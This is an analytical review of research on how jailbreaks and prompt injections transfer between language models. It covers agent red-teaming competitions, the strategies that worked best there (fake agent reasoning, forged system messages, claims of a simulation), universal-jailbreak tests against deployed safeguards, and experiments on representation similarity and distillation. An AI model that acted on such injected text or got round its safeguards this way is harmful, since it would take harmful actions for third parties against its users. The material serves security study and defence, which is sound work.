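| Claim that the agent is in a simulation with its own controls | 21 | 9 | 63 | 0.920 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 0.829 | 1 |
| Rules made to look important through formatting | 7 | 6 | 18 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Invented ethical modes that change how rules apply | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.991 | 1 |
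| Harmless opening, followed by malicious instructions | 3 | 9 | 19 | 0.845 | 9 |

The main evidence for universality in the 2026 paper is the largest cluster, which contains 63 slight variations on one template. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which involved very different actions.

The cluster's 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of scenario and model, so they don't show that the template works in all 21 scenarios on all nine models. The cluster also leaves out failed attempts, so the template's success rate is unknown. It is a very strong attack if its writer submitted it 100 times, but an ordinary one if he submitted it 5,000 times. Across the competition, attempts that presented the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, which suggests some caution about the template's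 strength. That category is much broader than this one template, though, and the template may well have done better than the category's average.

Each of the four clusters with the widest reach has a single writer. These clusters show that a persistent attacker can use one template against many targets, but not that different people, searching independently, find the same weak point. The fifth cluster has nine writers and covers nine models, but only three scenarios, and the organisers note that participants may have known the same techniques beforehand.

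The five clusters hold 117 texts, less than 5% of even the reduced collection of 2,679, so most successful attacks were not universal by this definition. Some carried over poorly between models, including 95 published by the organisers that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model.

The clustering method affects these numbers. Two texts that don't resemble each other much can land in the same cluster if a chain of similar texts links them. A text that repeats a template but includes a long description of its particular task may differ too much from the others to be included. The 2025 study used the same embedding model but linked two attacks only if their similarity was above 0.9 and they targeted different scenarios. Its clusters should therefore be tighter, and their number and size aren't comparable with those of 2026.

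The 2025 study also tested one template more directly, by inserting a plain harmful request for each scenario. The template worked in 58% of all scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These rates have a known denominator, which the clusters lack, and they are the strongest evidence for a universal template in either competition. However, all five models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the study doesn't give a comparable rate for a robust model.

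### Which strategies worked best

To identify strategies in the 2026 data, the organisers had a language model describe the tactics in every submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped similar descriptions, used a stronger model to help condense the groups, and checked the result by hand. This left 27 strategies, and a typical attempt used about four of them.

Texts that imitate the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by requests to stop thinking about safety (4.1%) and promises of reward or threats of punishment (4.0%). The least successful strategies were invented meanings for ordinary words and switches between languages, both at 1.9%, and emotional appeals, at 1.6%. Fake reasoning had also been common in 2025, as had forged system messages, variants of which had broken every model and succeeded in every scenario.

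Rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% across strategies and from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, so the choice of strategy made less difference in this competition than the choice of target. The strategy ranking is also observational. Each strategy is credited for attempts that also used three others, and one participant could change a strategy's rate by submitting the same idea thousands of times. The organisers acknowledge this bias but kept the duplicates because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

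The most effective strategies depended on the kind of agent. Hiding a harmful command among harmless ones was the only strategy to appear on more than one of the organisers' top-three lists for tool use, coding and computer use. The lists for model families overlapped more. Fake reasoning worked well against GPT, Claude and open-weight models. GPT and Claude models were also susceptible to forged formatting that seems to mark the end of one message and the start of another, while open-weight models had other weaknesses.

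The ranking changed in the transfer test, where forged tool commands, forged formatting and invented earlier messages each transferred about 30% of the time, and fake reasoning 27%. The organisers suggest that reasoning formats differ between models, so fake reasoning written for one may not work on another. The differences in transfer rate are small, and the rates again come mostly from attacks on the less robust models.

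### Is the shared weakness in how models follow instructions?

The abstract of the 2026 paper says that the universal attacks suggest fundamental weaknesses in "instruction following architectures", but the body points to aspects that large models share, "such as instruction following training". These are different explanations. An architecture is the design of the network, which includes taking in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Training determines what a network of that design does with the sequence, and a developer can change the training without changing the design. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, makes the more careful claim that universal attacks transferred "potentially" by exploiting shared weaknesses in instruction-following behaviour. It leaves the cause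 of that behaviour open.

The strategies offer some support for the general idea. Fake reasoning, forged system messages and invented conversation history all make a stranger's text look like something the agent would normally trust. Such attacks should work on any model that judges a text's authority partly by its appearance. The largest cluster also fits, since its attackers present their text as controls that rank above the agent's ordinary instructions.

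But the organisers found these strategies by sorting attacks that participants had chosen to write. They knew from earlier competitions and publications that forged system messages often work, so the participants wrote many of them. An equally common weakness that nobody thought to exploit wouldn't appear in the data. A fair test would compare equal numbers of texts with and without a claim of authority, using the same requests, scenarios and models.

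A shared architecture could explain why every model failed at least sometimes, but not why Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about eight times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Differences in training are a plausible explanation for that gap, but the competition can't confirm it, because closed developers disclose little about their training and the organisers didn't vary it. The architecture may make injections possible in every model, while training determines how often they succeed.

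### Capability and reasoning

If robustness came with general ability, the problem would shrink as models improve. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31 (95% interval about −0.74 to 0.29), but with only 13 models, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.3$). The data are too few to show a link or to rule out a fairly strong one.

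Individual comparisons show that ability alone does not make a model robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The 2025 study found a similar contrast between o3-mini and o4-mini. Among models from the same developer, more capable models were often more robust, as with Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. But a developer's newer or larger models may also get better safety training, so greater ability may not be the cause.

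Reasoning before acting might help an agent notice that an instruction came from a third party. In 2025, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust to attacks, while longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini. The only direct comparison in 2026 was on Kimi K2, where the attack success rate was five percentage points lower with reasoning.

With 2,449 attacks on each version, the five-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning may have helped a little more than the figures show, since 211 of the attacks were included because they had worked on the reasoning version. But this is only one model, and if its developer also trained the two versions differently, reasoning is not the only difference between them. It is also not known whether fake reasoning, the most successful strategy, works as well on a model that writes its own reasoning.

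### Results since the 2026 competition

The organisers planned to repeat the competition every quarter, and Gray Swan's collections of attacks have become a standard test for new models. Scores on these tests can differ greatly from competition rates. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from one Gray Swan benchmark broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. The competition's 0.5% rate is calculated over every attempt, while the benchmark, like the transfer test, uses attacks that have already worked.

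Those three figures also show that the risk is spread unevenly. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure of 63% means that Opus 4.5 was close to immune in some cases and quite vulnerable in others.

Newer models do better on a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely applicable attacks, and that it replaced the 2025 version because Claude models had almost stopped failing that one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 failed within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 2.0%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes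 Anthropic's figures for other developers' models of 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The large gaps between developers have thus persisted. A low score on a fixed collection of attacks is mainly evidence that old attacks no longer transfer to the new model, and weaker evidence that it would resist new ones written for it. Gray Swan's organisers also gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer Reflection used prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan in safety training. Some of the improvement may come from exposure to these kinds of attack in training.

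The attacker's ability matters as much as the collection. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to write attacks and ran it against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the 2026 competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The organisers' upper limit therefore applies only to the attackers who took part. People with much less information can do far worse than the competitors. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, whose instructions warned it about such emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

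## Expert tests of deployed safeguards

Even if thousands of competitors rarely break a system, a few specialists with enough time still could. In another kind of test, a skilled team gets one system, usually with its filters switched on, and a set of dangerous questions. The team looks for a single method that gets useful answers to most of the questions, and the result is the time or money the team needed to find it.

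In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that serious misuse, such as making a weapon, takes many exchanges with a model. Finding a new trick for each question would slow an attacker down, so they need a universal jailbreak that works across many questions.

An attack success rate (ASR) over many attackers measures how often attempts succeed, not how many questions a single method works for. Suppose two systems each receive 10,000 attempts on a set of 50 questions. On the first, 200 attempts succeed, but each successful text works for only one question. On the second, 20 succeed, all with the same method, which works for 45 of the 50 questions. The first system has an ASR of 2% and the second 0.2%, yet the second is far more useful to someone who needs a long series of answers.

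### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its standard is demanding. The answers have to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so an attack that gets past the refusals but ruins the answers wouldn't count.

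The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Breaking the newer system took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The fortyfold increase in time therefore compares finding an existing attack with inventing one. It shows that the newer system resisted publicly known attacks, but nobody measured how long it would have taken to invent an attack on the older one.

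Three other comparisons show how uneven the protection is:

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (both tested on biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject (same model) | 10 minutes for another kind of misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed one |

Davies calls the time taken to break a system "a pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason. If two systems are equally hard to break and a breakthrough is equally likely in every hour of work, one search will take at least $r$ times as long as the other with probability $2/(1+r)$. That is 18% for a tenfold difference and 5% for a fortyfold one, so a tenfold gap between two single tests could be luck. The time also depends on the team, which gets better with practice. Davies says his team has answered each advance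 in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so seven hours today may reflect a stronger defence than seven hours two years ago.

He attributes the improvement to the developers' effort and investment, and thinks greater model capability has contributed little. His evidence on capability comes from the 2025 agent competition, where scores on a science test explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Capability is therefore unlikely to have caused a fortyfold change, although the competition measured something different from the timed tests. His claim about investment is based on the institute's experience working with developers, since the institute publishes no measure of what each one spent.

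### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a well-documented example from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put filters around a model to check what the user sends and what the model writes. They first wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is and isn't permitted. They then had language models generate examples of permitted and prohibited content, and trained the filters on these.

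Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to most of ten forbidden questions, in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one.

However, the early version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the share of refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in 260 requests, and the computing power needed by 23.7%. In automated tests of this version, 86% of attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The two best-known results, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak and hardly any extra refusals, therefore come from different versions. Anthropic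 opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four people got past the safeguards on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Davies's team also worked with Anthropic on the classifiers and found several attacks, and the two teams then fixed the weaknesses together. So the classifiers made a universal jailbreak much harder to find, but not impossible.

### Putting a price on a universal jailbreak

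Expert hours are hard to compare between teams. In the nonprofit FAR.AI's study *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same prepared attacks on systems from four developers and estimated the cost in dollars. They assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

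The questions covered five domains, with 72 in each. An attack counted as universal on a system if it succeeded on at least 75% of the questions in at least one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on 8 questions per domain. Only attacks that worked on at least half went on to a second round of 24, and the team tested those that passed that round on all 72.

Grok 4.5 fell to 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the numbers were 18 and 231. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search were:

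| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

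These estimates assume an attacker who owns FAR.AI's tools and tries the attacks in random order. He tests each on 8 questions, and if it works on at least half, he extends the test to 103 tries to make sure that it is reliable. His expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \cdot \big[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\big] \cdot \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \cdot r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one try and $s$ is the average chance that an attack passes the first test, so the bracket gives the average number of tries per attack. $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool and $w_v$ is the chance that attack $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction gives the number of attacks the attacker goes through before one passes. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and grows if they are variations on one idea, because the attacker is then looking for a single weakness.

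As an invented example, suppose each try costs 5 cents, 10% of 1,000 attacks pass the first test, the $w_v$ add up to 40, and $r$ is 2. The attacker needs 17.5 tries per attack and goes through 25 attacks. After doubling for the near-copies, the total cost is about $44.

FAR.AI's headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini come from a simpler calculation, which divides the money spent on testing a system by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the fuller model gives $206. It also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. The announced gap of more than a hundredfold compares these simple averages with a limit from the fuller model. If we use the fuller model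 throughout and take the median over the five domains, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini. Timm and colleagues varied the model's assumptions and got different dollar amounts but the same ranking.

### What "held" means

The $14,200 is a lower limit that depends on how many attacks Timm and colleagues tried, not a measured price. When no attack succeeds, the $w_v$ add up to nearly zero and the formula gives a nearly infinite cost. They therefore replace the sum with 3, because if a pool contained three successes on average, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The limit is the same in all 12 unbroken cells of the table, so it doesn't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger.

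The limit also applies to the average cost. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but a lucky attacker could spend much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 63% of random searches would succeed for less.

The automated judge may have missed some successful attacks, especially in biology. In a comparison with human labels, it missed 33% of the real successes in that domain. An attack that worked on every biology question would therefore be expected to score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten attacks did reach that threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini should still be treated with some caution. Judge errors are a less likely explanation for the Claude and GPT results. People read 200 answers from two earlier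 models by the same developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed answers.

Timm and colleagues tested only attacks that were fixed in advance, which is the most important restriction of their study. They left out methods that keep adjusting an attack to the target's responses, although they say these can be especially effective against the most robust systems. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

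Results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a system that resists 1,500 prepared attacks may not resist a specialist for a day. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a break of the newest ChatGPT in about six hours, probably the same one. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The update may have helped GPT-5.5 in FAR.AI's test, which came later.

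### What developers report about their newest systems

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its risks and how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. In tests without the full set of production safeguards, against attackers who adapted over the course of a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the added safeguards.

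Penligent, a security company, writes on its blog that, according to the card, the UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The attacks kept working throughout long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its release and found nothing, possibly because of these fixes, because FAR.AI's attacks were simpler, or both.

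OpenAI worked more on the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the greater robustness extends to longer tasks. A refusal rate doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists, because a single attack could account for most of the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse.

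### What the differences say about transfer

FAR.AI's study is also a kind of transfer test, because every system faced the same attacks and the red-teamer hadn't tailored them to any one system. Of the 500 attacks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 were universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. These two developers' systems therefore share enough weaknesses for many of the same attacks to break both. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which rules out the simplest version of the shared-weakness idea, that one attack works about equally well on every deployed system.

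The models inside those two systems may still have the weakness, because filters could be hiding it. For example, an attack might get a harmful answer from each of two models 60% of the time. If one developer's filters stop 99% of those answers and the other developer has no filters, the measured success rates would be 0.6% and 60%.

Filters seem to account for much of the gap. Timm and colleagues attribute the robustness of the strongest systems to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which held up in every domain of FAR.AI's test, refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks. The two tests used different attacks, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much the filters add, but the model alone is clearly easier to jailbreak than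 the whole system.

In the UK institute's comparison of subjects, the same model took five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on something else. Its general tendency to follow a cleverly worded instruction can't have changed between the two tests, so the extra protection must have been specific to biology. The institute names separate monitoring models as one protection that developers sometimes build for a single kind of misuse. Outside the protected subject, the model is about as easy to break as an open-weight one.

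The timed tests provide little evidence about transfer in the strict sense, because the institute's experts tailor each attack to one system and publish no results for the same attack on others. To find out whether the well-defended models share the weakness, researchers would need the developers' cooperation, either to run the same attacks on all four models with the filters off or to record which layer stopped each attack. The organisers of the 2026 agent competition ran their transfer test with filters off, and the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred well to the other models.

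## Does similarity between models predict transfer?

Attackers and developers would both like to know in advance which models, if any, share weaknesses. Angell and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over more reliably between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. They found that very similar models shared weaknesses, but so did some models that were not similar.

### Comparing models on harmless prompts

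Each layer of a language model represents every token in a prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. We can't compare these vectors directly between models, because they may differ in length and the twelfth number in one model has no fixed relation to the twelfth number in another. Angell and colleagues therefore adapted a score that Huh and colleagues introduced in 2024, which depends only on which prompts have nearby vectors in each model.

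Suppose we give five prompts to two models and note, for each prompt, which of the other four has the nearest vector:

| Prompt | Nearest in model X | Nearest in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Birthday poem |
| Sorting a list in code | Fixing a loop in code | Fixing a loop in code |
| Fixing a loop in code | Sorting a list in code | Sorting a list in code |
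| Birthday poem | Bread recipe | Cake recipe |

Each model gives five links from a prompt to its neighbour. Three links are the same in both models, and there are seven different links in all, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. With $G_X$ and $G_Y$ for the two sets of links, the general formula is

$$m(X, Y) = \frac{|G_X \cap G_Y|}{|G_X \cup G_Y|}$$

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. A score of 0.28 means the two models have about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours in common, and 0.5 means about 67. Two unrelated sets of neighbours would have about one in common. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

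Because the prompts were harmless, the score shouldn't depend on how the models refuse. But the researchers took the vectors from four fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. They tuned the score to the outcome it was meant to predict, so it may do somewhat worse on new models.

### What the score predicted

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten answers to each attack from every model, over two million in all. They then measured how well an attack's mean score on a source model predicts whether its best score on a target model reaches 0.5.

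They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeds on the target had a higher score on the source than a randomly chosen attack that fails, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if four attacks score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and only those with 0.9 and 0.4 succeed on the target, there are four ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher source score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

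Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but less similar pairs had both low and high AUROCs. High similarity was a good sign that attacks strong on the source model would be the ones that worked on the target, while low similarity predicted little. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose more linearly with similarity.

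The 380 values are not all independent. The researchers averaged the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values, and every model appears in 19 of them. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more. They form 15 pairs, of which three are Llama with Llama and one is Qwen with Qwen, so these four same-family pairs could produce much of the trend among large models. Averaging also hides any difference between the two directions, and other experiments have found that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

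A high AUROC also doesn't mean that many attacks transfer. If 5,000 attacks work on the source and only the strongest 100 of them work on the target, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though 98% of the attacks fail to transfer. An attacker can use the measure to decide which attacks to try first, but not to estimate how many will work.

Similarity may also be a proxy for other factors. Two models from the same family, as in 57 of the 190 pairs, usually have the same developer and much the same training data. Ability could matter too, since some of the 33 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code or a rare language, and a model too weak to decode the request can't give a harmful answer to it. Ability might then explain both why two capable models resemble each other on harmless prompts and why the same disguises work on them. Looking only at pairs from different families, and comparing models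 of equal ability, would remove some of this doubt.

Calculating the score requires the internal vectors of both models, so an outsider can't use it to predict transfer to a closed model. The closed model's developer could use it to compare their model with the open-weight models that attackers are likely to practise on.

### Making one model more like another

A correlation can't show whether similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to make models more similar and see whether transfer increased. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The student was the source of the attacks and the teacher was the target. They tested three pairs from different families, with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as teachers.

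The students learned from the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers mixed in refusals that the student had written before training. They never sent a harmful request to a teacher while training its student. An attacker could copy a closed model in the same way without asking it anything suspicious, though all three teachers here were open-weight.

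Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, with Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student. These two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because models in the same family have already learned from the same data or from each other.

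Transfer rose during training too. For attacks that were strong on the student, the average best score on the teacher increased in every pair, whatever cut-off the researchers used for "strong". New suffixes optimised on the trained students also transferred better than suffixes optimised on the original students.

The teacher didn't change, so each of the 10,329 attacks in the fixed set was as effective against it after the distillation as before. The distillation changed which attacks counted as strong on the student, so that strength on the student became a better predictor of success on the teacher. Suppose that before training, 2,000 attacks are strong on the student and 800 of them (40%) work on the teacher, and that after training, 1,000 are strong on the student and 600 of those (60%) work on the teacher.

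That could happen because the student now resembles the teacher or because it has become harder to break. The training data contained 5,120 refusals, which may have made the student more robust. If so, only the best attacks would still be strong on it, and the best attacks tend to work on many models, as they did in the 2026 agent competition. This objection applies less to the experiment with new suffixes, because the attack texts themselves changed, but that experiment also counts only suffixes that are strong on the student.

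Training on another model's answers can also change things like the student's writing style, its abilities and the way it begins an answer. A useful control would be a second student that gets the same refusals but learns from an unrelated third model. If attacks from that student transferred to the original teacher just as well, resemblance to the teacher couldn't be the reason for the transfer. The published comparisons are between each student and the same model before this training.

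Another reason for caution is that similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. If so, the score doesn't capture everything in the training that made attacks transfer. They still conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the models' representations, not only gaps in safety training. Their experiments show that imitating harmless answers can improve transfer, which is surprising and important, but three pairs and no control student are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion about the cause.

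### Models that learned from each other

Some models have already learned from another model's answers, as Vicuna did from ChatGPT's. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced GCG, notes that attacks on image classifiers often transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. It proposes distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way as a test. Angell and colleagues came close to that test by distilling open-weight models instead.

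The 2023 figures only partly support the idea that this relationship helped the suffixes work on GPT-3.5. The better of the two suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and 31.7% to PaLM 2, a Google model. If Vicuna's relationship to ChatGPT were the main reason for the transfer, the suffix would probably have done clearly better on GPT-3.5 than on the other two. This comparison is rough, because the baselines and the number of tries differed between targets.

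The same researchers also optimised suffixes on LLaMA models that had been fine-tuned on Claude's answers. These suffixes had a higher average success rate across a set of black-box targets than suffixes from other sources. This is only limited evidence for ancestry, because an ancestry effect should appear mainly on Claude, and an average over several targets can't show whether it did. Models trained on Claude's answers may simply be better for optimising suffixes, whatever the target.

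The evidence is stronger when one model is built directly from another. Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model for their own product. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG on several open-weight models and tested the resulting attacks on five fine-tuned versions of each. Attacks made on a version's own starting model consistently transferred better than attacks made on unrelated models.

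Their measure counts an attack only if it succeeds on both source and target, so a source that is hard to break would have low transfer rates everywhere. But each model served both as the ancestor of its own fine-tuned versions and as an unrelated source for the others. If some sources were just easier to attack, they would have had the highest transfer rates everywhere, including on versions of other models. Tan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use the starting model's internal activity to predict which attacks would transfer, so something that affects transfer is already present before fine-tuning.

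A company that fine-tunes a public model should assume that attackers can use the original to prepare attacks in private. Attacks transfer less well between models that only belong to the same family. They transferred poorly between different sizes of Llama 2 and between different sizes of Qwen2.5.

### Image attacks that did not transfer

Many language models now accept images, which attackers can use as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected attacks through images to transfer between models, because attacks on image classifiers and text attacks on language models had both done so. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, they tested more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer.

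These models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called the connector converts those into vectors the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the text. For every model they attacked, the researchers were able to optimise an image that made it give harmful answers to many different requests. But these universal images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

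Optimising one image on eight models at once didn't make it transfer either. The image broke all eight, in about as many steps as it takes to break one, but failed on every model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image offers too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has around $10^{100}$ possible values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With that many options, a search can probably exploit the quirks of each of the eight models separately, without finding a weakness they share.

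The researchers then tried models that were nearly identical, all made from the same starting parameters:

| How the target differed from the source | Result |
|---|---|
| Additional training data | Harmfulness score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the source |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Connector trained alone first, then together with the language model | No transfer |

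When the sources were eight close relatives of the target, the image worked almost as well as possible on the target, except when the target was the model whose connector had first been trained alone. So similarity predicted transfer here, but the models had to be far more alike than two products from different companies would be. The exception suggests that the connector matters a great deal.

### Shared text and private coordinates

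Gupta and colleagues explain the difference between text and images with their distinction between attacks on the shared input and attacks on a model's internal numbers. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so an attack written in one model's coordinates will represent something else in another model.

They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and compute its output as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has rotated coordinates, with $\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde{w} = Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to $x$ affects them equally. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal representation, the effects are

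$$\Delta_{\text{source}} = w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{target}} = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

In two dimensions, let $w$ and $\delta$ both be $(1, 0)$. The attack changes the first network's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is $(0, 1)$ and the second network's output doesn't change. With a random rotation, the attack pushes the output in the wrong direction half the time, and its typical effect shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size in language models, the best attack on the first network changes the second network's output by only about 1.2% as much on average, in either direction.

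The proof assumes that both networks respond identically to every input, so the transfer of input attacks follows immediately. Real models respond differently to many inputs, and the proof doesn't explain why they should make the same mistakes on adversarial ones. It is useful because it shows that two models with identical behaviour can respond completely differently to an internal attack.

The experiments fit this account well. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data, varying only the random numbers used in training. Noise added to the picture worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that weren't used to make it. Noise added to an internal layer rarely worked on other classifiers, though it sometimes did at the first layer, where the networks had perhaps not yet diverged much.

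The language-model experiment used 80 optimised vectors, fed in directly in place of words. These "soft prompts" could break the source model, the one they were optimised on, but had almost no effect on independently developed models. Results on the source model varied widely between runs, so this experiment is less conclusive than the one on classifiers.

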